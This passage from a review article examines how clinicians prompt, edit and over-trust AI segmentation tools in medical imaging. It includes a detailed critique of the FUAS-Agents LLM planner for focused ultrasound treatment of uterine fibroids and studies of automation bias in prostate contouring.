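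The assumed times look too short. Magg and colleagues timed 20 medical students, who averaged 11.37 seconds for a box and 4.22 seconds for a click. At that pace, SonoBase would need about 16 seconds and MedSAM2 about 32. Neither estimate includes the time to check the result. The students aimed for tight boxes and exact centres, though, so a clinician in a hurry might be quicker.

The total time grows quickly if each slice needs its own prompt. *RadioActive* got its best scores with a box on every slice, but calls this approach unrealistic. The micro-ultrasound study also used a box on every slice. Its scans averaged 35 slices, so at the students' pace, drawing the boxes for one patient would take more than six minutes.

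### Why computed prompts flatter the model

Few benchmarks involve a person. *Deep Interactive Segmentation of Medical Images* (Marinov, Jäger and colleagues, 2023), a review of 121 interactive methods, describes the usual substitute, a "robot user", which is a program that places the prompts using the correct outline.

In Sakinis and colleagues' version, the program compares the model's mask with the correct one and marks every pixel that the model wrongly left out or included. It then places the next click, most often deep inside a large error. The researchers automated the clicks because nobody could click by hand through all the images that training requires. A clinician cannot make this comparison for a new patient, because the correct outline does not exist yet. A real user may draw the box too loosely, misjudge a faint edge or overlook the error that most needs correcting.

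The loss of accuracy with real users depends on the images and the people. Magg and colleagues had 20 students place boxes and clicks on CT slices of the wrist, lower leg, shoulder and hip, and tested the same models with the students' prompts and with computed ones. The loss was small. With the students' prompts, the Dice score was lower by an average of 0.021 for models that work on single slices and 0.011 for 3D models.

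These conditions were favourable, because bones stand out clearly on CT and the students had practised, with written feedback, until they followed the instructions consistently. Small differences still sometimes had large effects. In one wrist scan, the same student clicked twice in nearly the same place, and the two resulting 3D masks overlapped with a Dice score of only 0.725.

*BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of real boxes. Its 2,500 online workers drew 25,000 boxes on 500 images, some of them medical, with 50 boxes per image. For the same image and model, the IoU varied by about 15 percentage points between users. On breast ultrasound, the largest version of SAM averaged 63.1% with people's boxes and 75.3% with exact ones, but the exact boxes were tested on a larger set of images, so the 12-point gap is only a rough guide. The workers were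 not clinicians, drew half of the boxes on phones, and worked from memory after seeing the target for three seconds, so clinicians would probably do better.

Drawing boxes carefully may not solve the problem, because Moskalenko and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely a box fitted the target and the quality of the resulting mask. Moving a box by one pixel sometimes changed the mask substantially.

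Tumours with blurred edges are a harder test. *Rethinking Annotator Simulation* (Marinov, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on whole-body PET scans, each with four medically trained annotators. In the first experiment, a quarter of the annotators' clicks fell outside the reference outline, whereas the four existing robot users tested always clicked in the right place. Dice scores with those robot users differed from scores with real annotators by 0.070 to 0.116 on average. When the team built a robot user that also misplaced a quarter of its clicks, the difference shrank to less than 0.04.

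Some of those stray clicks landed on bright areas outside the reference outline, where the annotator may have disagreed with the expert about what was tumour rather than slipped. A robot user's clicks always follow the reference, so a benchmark that relies on them cannot measure how the software performs when a clinician would outline the tumour differently from the expert.

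## A focused ultrasound planner tested in three modes

FUAS-Agents is software that plans focused ultrasound treatment, also called focused ultrasound ablation surgery (FUAS), for uterine fibroids. It outlines the fibroid on an MRI scan, estimates a dose from the outline and writes a treatment plan. The clinical team delivers the treatment. In *Autonomous Multi-Modal LLM Agents for Treatment Planning in Focused Ultrasound Ablation Surgery*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the outlining in autonomous, click and box modes on the same patients.

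The outlines scored much higher on average with one to three clicks than with no input, and higher than with a box. The averages suggest that the clicks helped mainly by keeping the software from missing the fibroid, and much less by refining the outline's edge. A missed fibroid can be hard to notice later, because the written plan may read well even when the outline is wrong.

### Four agents and a shared memory

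In FUAS-Agents, an agent is a program that does one part of the job and passes its result on. Three of the four run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A doctor supplies the MRI scan, its written report and the patient's details, and the agents then work in turn:

1. The Planner Agent splits the request into tasks, such as preparing the scan, outlining the fibroid, estimating the dose and writing the text.
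2. The Executor Agent runs the tools. One model outlines the fibroid, and another estimates the dose.
3. The Strategy Agent writes the treatment plan. Its LLM is a version of Qwen3 that the team trained further on treatment reports from about 1,800 fibroid patients.
4. The Optimizer Agent combines the mask, the dose and the text into one plan, checks it and revises it.

A memory module stores clinical guidelines, fibroid protocols and records of past procedures, and the system searches it for relevant passages while it plans.

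If a plan still fails the check after two revisions, FUAS-Agents stops revising it and hands the case to a senior physician. But this rule covers only faults that the check detects, so a plan with an undetected fault passes at the first attempt, and nobody marks it as a problem case.

The hand-over may also be uncommon. An appendix lists a 75% success rate for the Strategy Agent. If this means a quarter of drafts fail the check, and revisions fail equally often, about 1.6% of cases would fail three times in a row. The real share could be higher, since a case that is hard the first time is probably still hard the third time.

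One sample plan in the paper is for a woman with several fibroids. Its six sections, from diagnosis to aftercare, include the order in which to treat the fibroids and advice to watch both legs for signs of nerve injury, but no energy setting. The plan also states that the team has explained the risks to the patient and her family, and that they have asked for the treatment. Such statements are routine in the hospital records the model was trained on. A doctor who approved the plan without reading it closely could document a conversation that never took place.

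### How the mask sets the dose

The dose model analyzes only the tissue inside the mask. Standard software computes 107 measurements of that tissue's brightness, shape and texture. A selection step keeps the 10 most useful. A model made of many small decision trees then uses these and clinical details to calculate a dose in kilojoules. In an earlier version of the paper, the three most influential measurements all described texture, and more complex texture was associated with higher doses.

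An error in the mask can therefore change the dose as well as the aim. Suppose the contour is too large and includes a strip of normal womb muscle, which usually looks different from a fibroid on MRI. The mix of tissues could make the texture look more complex and raise the estimate. The plan would then cover healthy tissue and recommend more energy for it.

Zhao and colleagues built and tested the dose model with outlines drawn by experts, so its scores don't apply to masks from the software. Even with expert outlines, the scores are modest. The current version reports an AUC of 0.714, which is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen high-dose patient than to a randomly chosen low-dose one. Guessing would score 0.5. An earlier version reported 0.84, from a test set of 14 patients. Most estimates there were within 50 kJ of the true dose, but the doses ranged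 from 15 to 245 kJ, so an error of that size could more than double a small dose.

The earlier version also describes the 69 patients whose data trained the dose model as 41 men and 28 women. Men do not get uterine fibroids, so either the description is wrong or most of these patients had other diseases.

### Three modes on the same 141 patients

For the segmentation test, the team used MRI scans and hand-drawn outlines from 702 patients at a single centre, 561 for training and 141 for testing. They started with a model from *Medical SAM 2* (Zhu, Hamdi and colleagues, 2024). This version of SAM2 keeps in memory slices that differ from one another and on which the model was confident, instead of the most recent ones.

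The table compares Medical SAM 2 before and after the extra training on fibroid scans.

| Mode | Dice before | Dice after | IoU before | IoU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 0.1577 | 0.6645 | 0.1170 | 0.6245 |
| Click (1–3 clicks) | 0.7670 | 0.8550 | 0.7245 | 0.8085 |
| Box | 0.7596 | 0.7724 | 0.7391 | 0.7574 |

The extra training made by far the largest difference in autonomous mode. Zhu and colleagues had always given their model a prompt during training, which was the correct mask half of the time and a click or a box otherwise. The model had never had to find a target by itself, so its poor performance without a prompt before the extra training is unsurprising.

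Oddly, the clicks scored 0.08 higher than the box on Dice, although a box usually beat a click in the benchmarks on other organs. The extra training also hardly improved the box score. This may be because three clicks can mark three fibroids, or the same fibroid on three slices, while a single box marks one region on one slice. The choice of slice also matters. In *Segment anything model 2*, Dong, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested SAM2 on 21 collections of medical images and found that its 3D results varied with the slices that the user marked and the direction in which the model worked through the scan.

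Fibroids can be outlined automatically with a Dice score higher than 0.66. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Uterine Fibroids* describes a network by Wang and colleagues that scored 0.956, using a set of 550 MRI images. *Deep learning enables automated MRI-based estimation of uterine volume* (Theis, Tonguc and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.96 for the whole womb in women having focused ultrasound, which is an easier task because each patient has one womb and it lies in roughly the same place. The groups used different scans, so their scores are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that the 0.66 comes partly from adapting a model designed for prompts. A hospital that wants fully automatic outlines may do better with a network built for that purpose.

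### How many clicks, and who placed them

A single click per patient would be the least work for a physician, but the paper has no clear result for it. An earlier version defines click mode as one point inside the target, while the current (third) version describes one to three clicks. Both versions report the same scores, 0.8550 and 0.8085, so it is unclear how good the outline is after one click or how much a second and third click improve it.

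The total for a patient may be more than three clicks. When Zhu and colleagues tested Medical SAM 2 on 3D scans, each slice had a 25% chance of receiving a prompt. FUAS-Agents takes scans of 25 slices. If the fibroid test followed the same procedure, about six slices per scan received prompts on average, and "one to three clicks" was the number for each of those slices. A physician who clicked on only one slice might get a worse outline than the table suggests. The loss could be small, though. On abdominal organs, Medical SAM 2 lost only about 2 points of Dice (out of 100) when the share of slices with a prompt fell from 100% to 5%.

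Zhao and colleagues do not say who placed the prompts in the test. A program probably did, because the training procedure for Medical SAM 2 generates prompts from the expert masks. In their own evaluation of Medical SAM 2, Zhu and colleagues had fifteen users, ten of them clinicians, prompt about a tenth of the test images. Zhao and colleagues mention no such group. If a program placed the prompts, clinicians would probably score somewhat lower than 0.8550.

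### What the averages imply

Comparing the average Dice and IoU scores for each mode gives some indication of how the errors were distributed. For a single mask with Dice score D, IoU equals D/(2 − D). If every autonomous mask had scored the average Dice of 0.6645, the average IoU would have been about 0.50, but the reported figure was 0.62. Dice and IoU are equal at 0 and 1 and differ most in between, so averages this close together mean that many masks were either very good or very bad.

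A simple illustration gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that a share m of the masks missed the fibroid completely, with a score of 0, and that all the others had the same Dice score, s. Then:

- average Dice = (1 − m) × s
- average IoU = (1 − m) × s/(2 − s)

Dividing the first line by the second gives 2 − s. In autonomous mode, this ratio is 0.6645/0.6245 = 1.064, so s = 0.936. The share of hits is 0.6645/0.936, or 71%, and the other 29% are misses.

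| Mode | IoU if all masks were alike | Reported IoU | Implied misses | Implied Dice of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 0.50 | 0.62 | 29% (41 of 141 patients) | 0.94 |
| Box | 0.63 | 0.76 | 21% (30 of 141) | 0.98 |
| Click | 0.75 | 0.81 | 9% (13 of 141) | 0.94 |

On these figures, clicks removed about two-thirds of the misses and left the quality of the other outlines almost unchanged. If clicks had improved only the quality of those other outlines, the average Dice score would have risen from 0.665 to just 0.669. The extra training seems to have helped click mode in the same way. For click mode before that training, the same calculation gives 19% misses and, again, a Dice score of 0.94 for the other outlines. For a spherical fibroid with a 30 mm radius, a score of 0.94 corresponds to a contour about 1.2 mm too small on every side, so clicks had little edge error left to correct.

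The illustration assumes that Zhao and colleagues counted each patient once when they averaged their scores. If they instead averaged over slices and gave a full score to each slice that the software rightly left blank, the autonomous averages could come from 57% correctly blank slices and 43% slices with a Dice score of only 0.21. This possibility should be taken seriously because the implied score of 0.98 in box mode corresponds to an edge error of about 0.4 mm on the same fibroid, and two experts would probably differ by more than that.

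Both readings involve many very poor masks, and we can calculate a minimum share without choosing between them. A mask's Dice score (D) exceeds its IoU by IoU × (1 − D). If D is at least 0.5, IoU is at least one-third, so the difference is at least a third of the mask's shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − D. In autonomous mode the average difference was 0.04, so masks scoring 0.5 or more can contribute at most 0.12 to the average shortfall of 0.3355. The remaining 0.2155 must come from masks scoring below 0.5. Since no mask can fall short by more than 1, at least about 22% of the autonomous masks scored below 0.5. The same calculation gives a minimum of 18% for the box and less than 1% for clicks, though the true shares may be higher in all three modes.

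Human input may therefore mainly prevent missed targets. A physician can quickly point to a fibroid, which gives the software the information it most often lacked. Clicking on the fibroid beforehand and checking the mask afterwards may also partly serve the same purpose, because a contour around the wrong tissue should be much easier to see than an edge that is 1 mm out. Zhao and colleagues could test this directly by publishing the score for each patient.

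### What the specialists' ratings measured

Four senior focused ultrasound specialists each rated 20 plans on a five-point scale, for a total of 80 ratings per quality. An earlier version of the paper describes 10 cases but gives the same percentages for three of the four qualities. The team also removed parts of the system one at a time and had the resulting plans rated. The table shows the share of ratings that were 4 or 5.

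| System | Completeness | Accuracy | Fluency | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Without the Executor (no mask or dose) | 36.3% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Without the Optimizer (no checking agent) | 82.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Without the memory (no stored guidelines) | 76.3% | 58.8% | 73.8% | 65.0% |

Compliance means that a plan follows ethical standards, safety protocols and regulations. Without the checking agent, compliance fell from 97.5% to 72.5%, or from 78 good ratings to 58. It fell even more without the memory, perhaps because the check is of little use without guidelines to compare the plan with.

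A plan can comply with the rules and still be wrong for the patient. Specialists rated the full system's plans 80 times. They gave good ratings, meaning a 4 or higher, 78 times for compliance and 64 times for accuracy, so at least 14 times a specialist considered a plan compliant but not accurate enough for a good rating.

The accuracy ratings are also weak evidence that the masks were right. When the team removed the mask and the dose, good ratings for accuracy fell only from 64 to 62. The specialists noticed that something was missing, since ratings for completeness fell sharply, but they apparently judged accuracy mostly from the text. The drop in accuracy ratings may also have been small because a plan without a mask has no mask errors to mark down, but the ratings still don't show that the masks were right. A better test would give specialists some plans with faulty masks and count how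 many they reject.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the wording of the plans with that of real treatment reports for about 200 patients outside the training set. On a standard measure of shared words, FUAS-Agents' language model scored 0.55, and the best of 11 other models scored 0.37. A model scores higher on this measure if it sounds like the reports it learned from. A plan that put the fibroid on the left instead of the right would score almost the same as a correct one, because only one word would differ.

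Nobody measured how long clinicians took to prompt the software and check its plans, how the system affected their workload, how well the treatments worked or whether patients were harmed. The four agents' running times add up to 116, or about two minutes if the unit is seconds. Antoniou and colleagues cite an average of 18 minutes for drawing the target by hand, so FUAS-Agents could save time, depending on how carefully the physician checks the mask and the text.

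### How a wrong mask could pass the later checks

The paper's sample cases include an MRI report of a 56 × 46 × 50 mm fibroid in the left wall of the womb. Suppose autonomous mode misses this fibroid and outlines a patch of normal muscle on the other side.

The Executor passes the mask on. Its listed success rate of 100% can only mean that the tools ran without failing, because many of the autonomous masks were poor. The Executor uses no language model, so it cannot compare the mask with the radiologist's written report.

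The dose model then measures the muscle and produces a dose, as it would for any tissue in the mask. The dose usually stays within the range of the training cases, so the estimate would probably look ordinary even though it is based on the wrong tissue.

The Strategy Agent writes its text largely from the radiologist's report, which gives the fibroid's correct location. The text can be correct and follow every guideline while the picture beside it shows the wrong target. If the Optimizer checks the text against the guidelines and the dose against the usual range, it will find no errors. Since no revision fails, the rule that sends cases to a senior physician does not apply.

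The physician who receives the finished plan is then the first person to see the mask. The mask comes with a plausible dose and well-written text, which may make the whole plan look more reliable than it is. In click mode, someone points at the fibroid before the software draws anything, so this error is much less likely to occur.

The software could catch many such errors by comparing the mask with the report. A roughly egg-shaped fibroid of 56 × 46 × 50 mm has a volume of about 67 cubic centimetres. If the mask has a volume of only 20 cubic centimetres, or is on the opposite side of the womb, the software should automatically stop the plan and send it to a person. The comparison would not catch a small stray blob beside the bowel, because a blob 10 mm wide adds only half a cubic centimetre, far less than the uncertainty in the report's measurements.

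The operator could also catch an error during treatment. The sample plan describes a fibroid that is visible on ultrasound, so the operator would see the target again on a live image before heating it. The operator might well notice then if the mask covered normal muscle, but could not see that the dose was wrong, because the tissue looks the same until the first burst. After that, the operator can watch the grey tone change and add energy if the estimate was too low, but cannot reverse a burn if it was too high.

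## Experiments in which clinicians edit AI outlines

Benchmarks measure how well software outlines a target, but hospital staff also need to know what happens when clinicians correct the outline, so researchers have asked clinicians to outline the same scans both by hand and by editing an AI outline. Starting from the AI outline nearly always saved time and made the clinicians' outlines more alike. It improved accuracy mainly when the AI was about as accurate as the clinician or better. When the AI was less accurate, clinicians corrected only some of its errors.

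### Outlining the whole prostate

Transurethral ultrasound ablation (TULSA) heats the prostate with an ultrasound source that the doctor inserts through the urethra. The doctor outlines the tissue to treat on an MRI scan, and the machine then controls the heating automatically, using MRI temperature readings. Profound Medical, which makes the machine, also offers an AI tool that outlines the prostate for the doctor to edit.

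The Society of Interventional Radiology's *Automated Prostate Segmentation for MRI-guided Transurethral Ultrasound Ablation* describes a test with three urologists and five radiologists. Each outlined 51 past TULSA scans twice, once by hand and once by editing an AI outline, with four weeks between sessions.

The radiologists' average time fell from 3.6 to 2.5 minutes, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. The urologists saved about 5.3 minutes, and their Dice score rose from 0.909 to 0.919. On a spherical prostate of 40 cubic centimetres, that rise would bring the outline only about 0.1 mm closer to the reference all the way around, so the main benefit was the time saved.

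The urologists probably had more time to save because they outline scans less often. Clarke (2024), in *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI companion tool for TULSA-PRO system*, reports that they saved 32% of their time. If both figures describe the same average times, the urologists took about 17 minutes by hand and 11 minutes with the AI, which is still more than four times as long as the radiologists took.

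Even the small gain in accuracy may partly reflect the choice of reference. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Profound developed the tool with a reference that combined the outlines of three radiologists, all of whom are authors of the study. If the study scored readers against those radiologists' outlines, a urologist who accepted the AI outline would have moved closer to their style and scored higher, even if the urologist's own outline was equally valid.

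The researchers also compared planning times in 153 treatments with the AI and 962 earlier treatments without it at the same institutions. Ben Leung, a Profound scientist who worked on the AI, says it shortens the procedure and the time under anaesthesia, but the society's article gives no planning times for either group. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of growing experience with the machine. One urologist in the study said the tool cut "overall procedure times by one-third", but the one-third saving Clarke reports is for outlining alone.

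### Outlining the cancer inside the prostate

MRI shows the edge of the prostate fairly clearly, but often not the edge of a cancer inside it. Unfold AI, made by Avenda Health, maps where the cancer is likely to be so that doctors can treat part of the prostate and spare the rest. Doctors have used it with Focal One, a robotic focused ultrasound system. In an interview, the urologist Wayne Brisbane said the main concern with this treatment is that cancer returns because the first treatment was incomplete (Wessling, 2024, *Doctor describes first robotic high intensity ultrasound procedures with Focal One*).

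In *Artificial Intelligence Improves the Ability of Physicians to Identify Prostate Cancer Extent*, Mota, Priester and Shubert (2024) tested the software with seven urologists and three radiologists. The ten readers outlined the cancer on MRI scans of 50 men, first by hand and then, at least four weeks later, with the AI. Each man had his prostate removed after the MRI scan, and a pathologist marked the cancer on slices of it. The researchers matched these slices to the scan, which let them use the tissue itself as the reference, a much stronger one than another doctor's reading of the same image.

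The readers adjusted the AI outline by changing a probability threshold, not by redrawing it with a brush. The software uses the MRI scan, biopsy results and a blood test to estimate the probability of cancer at each point in the prostate, and it suggests an outline. A higher threshold gives a smaller outline. The software also displays a confidence figure for whether the outline contains all the significant cancer. This figure comes from a table based on past cases in which the true extent was known, according to the FDA clearance summary hosted by Innolitics (2022).

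The researchers also scored a simple alternative, which is to treat the whole half of the prostate that contains the cancer.

| Outline | Held the whole tumour | Share of the cancer inside | Share of other prostate tissue inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1.6% | 38.2% | 3.8% |
| With AI | 72.8% | 97.4% | 27.9% |
| Half the prostate | 86.0% | 98.4% | 46.6% |

Only 8 of the 500 outlines drawn by hand contained the whole tumour, compared with 364 with the AI. The hand-drawn outlines were far too small, because much of a prostate cancer can be invisible on MRI. The AI outlines were much larger and included over a quarter of the tissue without significant cancer. Including that tissue is probably worthwhile to capture the whole cancer, but the share of outlines that contain the whole tumour is a poor measure on its own, because an outline around the entire prostate would score 100%.

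Outlining half the prostate also did better on that measure than the AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Mota and colleagues had chosen men whose cancer appeared to be on one side, which favours the half-prostate method. In an earlier study described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Study says AI mapping more effective than MRI*, half-prostate outlines missed significant cancer in nearly half of cases.

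Part of the AI's benefit may come from doctors learning to draw larger outlines. When they outlined cases by hand again after using the software, they did much better than before. Every doctor also worked by hand first and with the AI second, so the main comparison may include some benefit from practice.

The study's main results do not include the software's suggested outline before anyone changed the threshold, so the study cannot show whether the readers improved the outline, made it worse or left it mostly unchanged. Seven of the eight authors worked for Avenda, co-founded it or advised it.

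### Why agreement is not accuracy

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) measured how well oncologists agreed with each other and with an expert reference. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs on CT scans of 15 patients. Two months later, they edited outlines from a commercial AI tool for the same patients. The oncologists did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers told them that the repeat scans came from new patients.

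With the AI, the Dice score between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, and the near-worst distance between the outlines fell from 15.9 mm to 4.7 mm. Each oncologist's own outlines were also more consistent between sessions.

Three experts then agreed on a reference outline for each patient. The researchers added ten more patients for this comparison. The table gives Dice scores against the reference, with the first oncologist's score before the slash and the second's after it.

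| Structure | AI alone | By hand | Edited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate (the target) | 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.93 |

For the prostate, both oncologists were significantly less accurate when they edited the AI outline than when they drew their own. Their edits raised the AI outline's score only about two-thirds of the way to that of their hand-drawn outlines. For the bladder, where the AI alone was as good as the oncologists, the edited outlines scored slightly higher than the hand-drawn ones.

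When clinicians edit an AI outline instead of drawing their own, their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls. Suppose two oncologists outline a prostate whose lower edge is faint. Drawing by hand, one puts the edge 2 mm too high and the other 2 mm too low, so they are 4 mm apart but each is only 2 mm from the true edge. If they both start from an AI outline that is 5 mm too high, one might lower the edge by 1 mm and the other by 2 mm. They would then be only 1 mm apart, but their errors would be 4 mm and 3 mm.

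The shared error is also harder to catch. When two hand-drawn outlines differ by 4 mm, a colleague comparing them can see that the edge is uncertain and look at the scan again. The colleague has no such warning when two edited outlines nearly coincide. If both oncologists approved every AI outline unchanged, they would agree perfectly no matter how inaccurate the outlines were.

Many studies of editing measure agreement between observers. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues reviewed 25 of them in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (2026) and found that editing automatic outlines made observers agree more, though the benefit was smaller in complex anatomy. In several studies, the observers saw the same scans again within a month, so they may have remembered their earlier outlines.

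### Did the oncologists trust the AI too much?

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may reflect automation bias, or that the oncologists may have seen them and judged them too small to matter. The researchers did not interview the oncologists, so the study cannot show which is right, but the size of the errors counts against the second explanation. The near-worst distance from the reference was 8.3 mm for the first oncologist's edited prostate outlines and 11.8 mm for the second's, compared with 9.7 mm for the unedited AI outlines. The safety margin around the prostate was typically 5–10 mm, and only 5–6 mm on the side facing the rectum.

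The reference may partly explain this result. The panel included two prostate radiation oncologists, but the paper does not say whether they were the same two who were tested. If they were, the reference could be biased towards the way they draw by hand.

To test the effect on radiation dose, the researchers also took plans made for the reference outline and calculated how much radiation would reach the oncologists' versions of the target. The edited targets appeared better covered than the hand-drawn ones, although they matched the reference less well. The hand-drawn outlines tended to be too wide in the middle of the prostate and extended outside the beam, while the edited ones were too small there and fitted inside it. An outline that leaves out part of the prostate can therefore appear well covered, because the missing part isn't included in the calculation.

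The researchers made a new treatment plan for each outline, and all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. This is reassuring about the planning, but it mainly shows that a planner can deliver enough radiation to whatever area is outlined. Any part of the prostate left outside the outline could still receive too little.

A better AI outline can improve agreement and accuracy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, had six oncologists outline 21 rectal cancer cases by hand, with an older AI system, or with a newer one. The researchers assigned the methods by drawing lots, and no oncologist saw the same case twice, so memory could not affect the result. The newer system gave the best agreement on the target (a Dice score of 0.95) and the best accuracy (0.94), and it cut total time by about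 59% compared with drawing by hand.

The accuracy score may be somewhat generous, because the AI had learned from outlines made at the same hospital as the reference treatment outlines. The records of Wang and colleagues also suggest that doctors' outlines shift towards the software's. For organs near the target, the Dice score for overlap between the final outlines and the older system's outlines was 0.80 before the hospital introduced that system and 0.88 once doctors were editing its output. The patients were different, but the software was the same, so the change probably came from the doctors. It could mean that they accepted errors, or that the AI had corrected some of theirs.

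### A brush against an AI pencil

Clinicians usually correct an AI outline with a digital brush, one slice at a time. *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy* (Mody, 2026) tested an alternative called an AI pencil. The user scribbles on an area that the outline missed or wrongly included, and a neural network redraws the outline in 3D, including on neighbouring slices.

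Four radiation oncologists and seven doctoral students in medical imaging AI corrected outlines of head and neck tumours in six patients, leaving at least a week between tools. The oncologists were faster with the pencil in all 24 comparisons, saving between 16% and 97% of the time (median 70%). The students were also faster with it every time, by 5% to 78%.

The pencil helped the oncologists least on the patient whose AI outline was already good. The first scribbles made that outline worse, and later ones improved it. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern with correcting clicks on ultrasound. Mody suggests that the network relies on its own prediction of the tumour when it has little input from the user. A brush may therefore be better for correcting a small local error.

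The pencil reduced the amount of drawing more consistently than the amount of scrolling. The oncologists drew at least 81% fewer pixels with it in every comparison, but they scrolled through more slices in 8 of the 24 comparisons. The students scrolled through more in 27 of their 42. One likely reason is that a scribble on one slice can change the outline on others, which the user then has to check. The software did not record the pauses in which users studied the result.

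Agreement between the oncologists was nearly the same with the brush (0.89) and the pencil (0.90). But the average Dice score between each oncologist's own brush and pencil outlines was only about 0.81. Switching tools apparently changed the outline more than switching oncologists did, which suggests that the tool affects where the final edge goes.

The results do not show which of the two outlines was better. The study scored the oncologists against their own final outlines, so it measured how quickly they reached a result they accepted. The students could see the correct outline while they worked. Varian, which makes radiotherapy equipment, funded the research.

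### How much time editing saves

The time saved depends heavily on the task. In *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* (Trimpl, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), nine clinicians used a tool that extends an outline from one slice to the rest of a tumour. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* covers healthy organs in the head and neck, which doctors outline to protect them from radiation. *BAT-RM* (2026) tested a system for cervical cancer with three groups of readers.

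| Source | What clinicians outlined | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimpl and colleagues | Lung tumours | 22 min | 19 min | 14% |
| Society of Interventional Radiology (radiologists) | Whole prostate | 3.6 min | 2.5 min | About 30% |
| Mota and colleagues | Cancer inside the prostate | 3.5 min | 2.0 min | 43% |
| *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* | Organs in the head and neck | 55 min | 27 min | 51% |
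| *BAT-RM* | Tumour, target and organs in the pelvis | 49–152 min | 12–29 min | 76–81% |

The 27 minutes for the head and neck include about 10 minutes for running the software and importing its outlines, and 17 minutes for reviewing and adjusting them.

AI outlines probably save the most time when much of the work is outlining ordinary organs. In *BAT-RM*, the visible tumour and the target around it accounted for 73% of the edits, while readers rarely changed the outlines of the small bowel or the femoral heads. A doctor can accept a good bladder outline almost at once, but still has to decide how far a tumour extends.

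Trimpl and colleagues recorded mouse movements to measure how clinicians spent their time. The AI tool cut drawing time by 23%, but the time spent on everything else, mostly looking and moving through the scan, was between 14 and 15 minutes per case with either method. This is reassuring, since the clinicians seem to have inspected the scans for about as long with AI as without it. The time needed for inspection also limits how much time AI can safely save. Clinicians would save the most time by approving outlines without looking at them, so a large saving is reassuring only if the study also measures accuracy.

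Edit counts alone also cannot show whether a reader approved an outline carefully. In *BAT-RM*, junior readers edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, senior readers 0.9 and experts 0.4. The experts may have recognised that most outlines were already good enough, or they may have checked them less carefully.

Faster outlining does not always lead to earlier treatment. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* reports that, at several hospitals, finished outlines often had to wait for a review session that staff had booked in advance. Saving a few minutes may matter more during TULSA, because the patient is under anaesthesia while the doctor plans.

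Clinicians can also use the time saved to outline more organs. In *Impact of deep learning on CT-based organ-at-risk delineation for flank irradiation*, twelve participants working on children's scans outlined 122 organs by hand and 254 when they revised AI outlines. This could matter for focused ultrasound, because the planning software in the Kuala Lumpur treatment protected only the structures the physician marked. A slightly inaccurate outline of the bowel may protect a patient better than no outline.

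### Does editing take less mental effort?

Even when editing an AI outline takes less time than drawing one, it may not be easier, because clinicians must pay steady attention to catch errors that may be rare. Researchers usually measure mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Few studies of outlining have used it, and their samples are very small.

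In *Adaptive Multi-scale Online Likelihood Network for AI-assisted Interactive Segmentation* (2023), a single expert rated the workload of a new tool at 52 out of 100 and an older one at 77. The new tool scored better on every part of the rating except time pressure. In *User Interaction in Semi-Automatic Segmentation of Organs at Risk*, two physicians marked organs with rough strokes or contours, and software used these marks to complete the outlines. One physician found the oesophagus the most demanding organ to outline with both methods, so the organ may matter as much as the tool. Both studies compared two kinds of software help, and neither compared editing an AI outline with drawing by hand.

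A larger study, *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), tested a different task. Eleven clinicians steered a robot through a model of blood vessels in six control modes, from direct control to sharing the movements with an AI. Workload differed across the modes overall, but no two modes differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

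In the shared mode where the AI handled rotation, clinicians tended to report less effort and frustration than under direct control. They gave the highest average workload ratings of any AI mode to the other shared mode, in which the AI handled translation (pushing and pulling the instrument). These differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to measure workload separately for each way of sharing a task, including each way of editing an outline.

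## Experiments in which the AI outline was known to be wrong

When clinicians leave an error in an AI outline, it is often unclear whether they missed it or judged it harmless. Some researchers have therefore used outlines with known errors and measured how much of the error remained after clinicians edited them. Clinicians usually changed faulty outlines in the right direction, but in the most detailed experiment they stopped well short of the true edge. Research on mammograms suggests that people are worst at catching what the software has left out.

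### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias (accepting or under-correcting a machine's errors) overlaps with anchoring, in which the first number or image people see pulls their later judgement towards it. People can also anchor on a colleague's work, as when a senior physician reviews a trainee's outline. Most experiments on outlines cannot separate automation bias from anchoring, but the effect on the patient is the same.

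In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate.

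A simple formula measures anchoring:

weight of the AI = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI estimate − own estimate)

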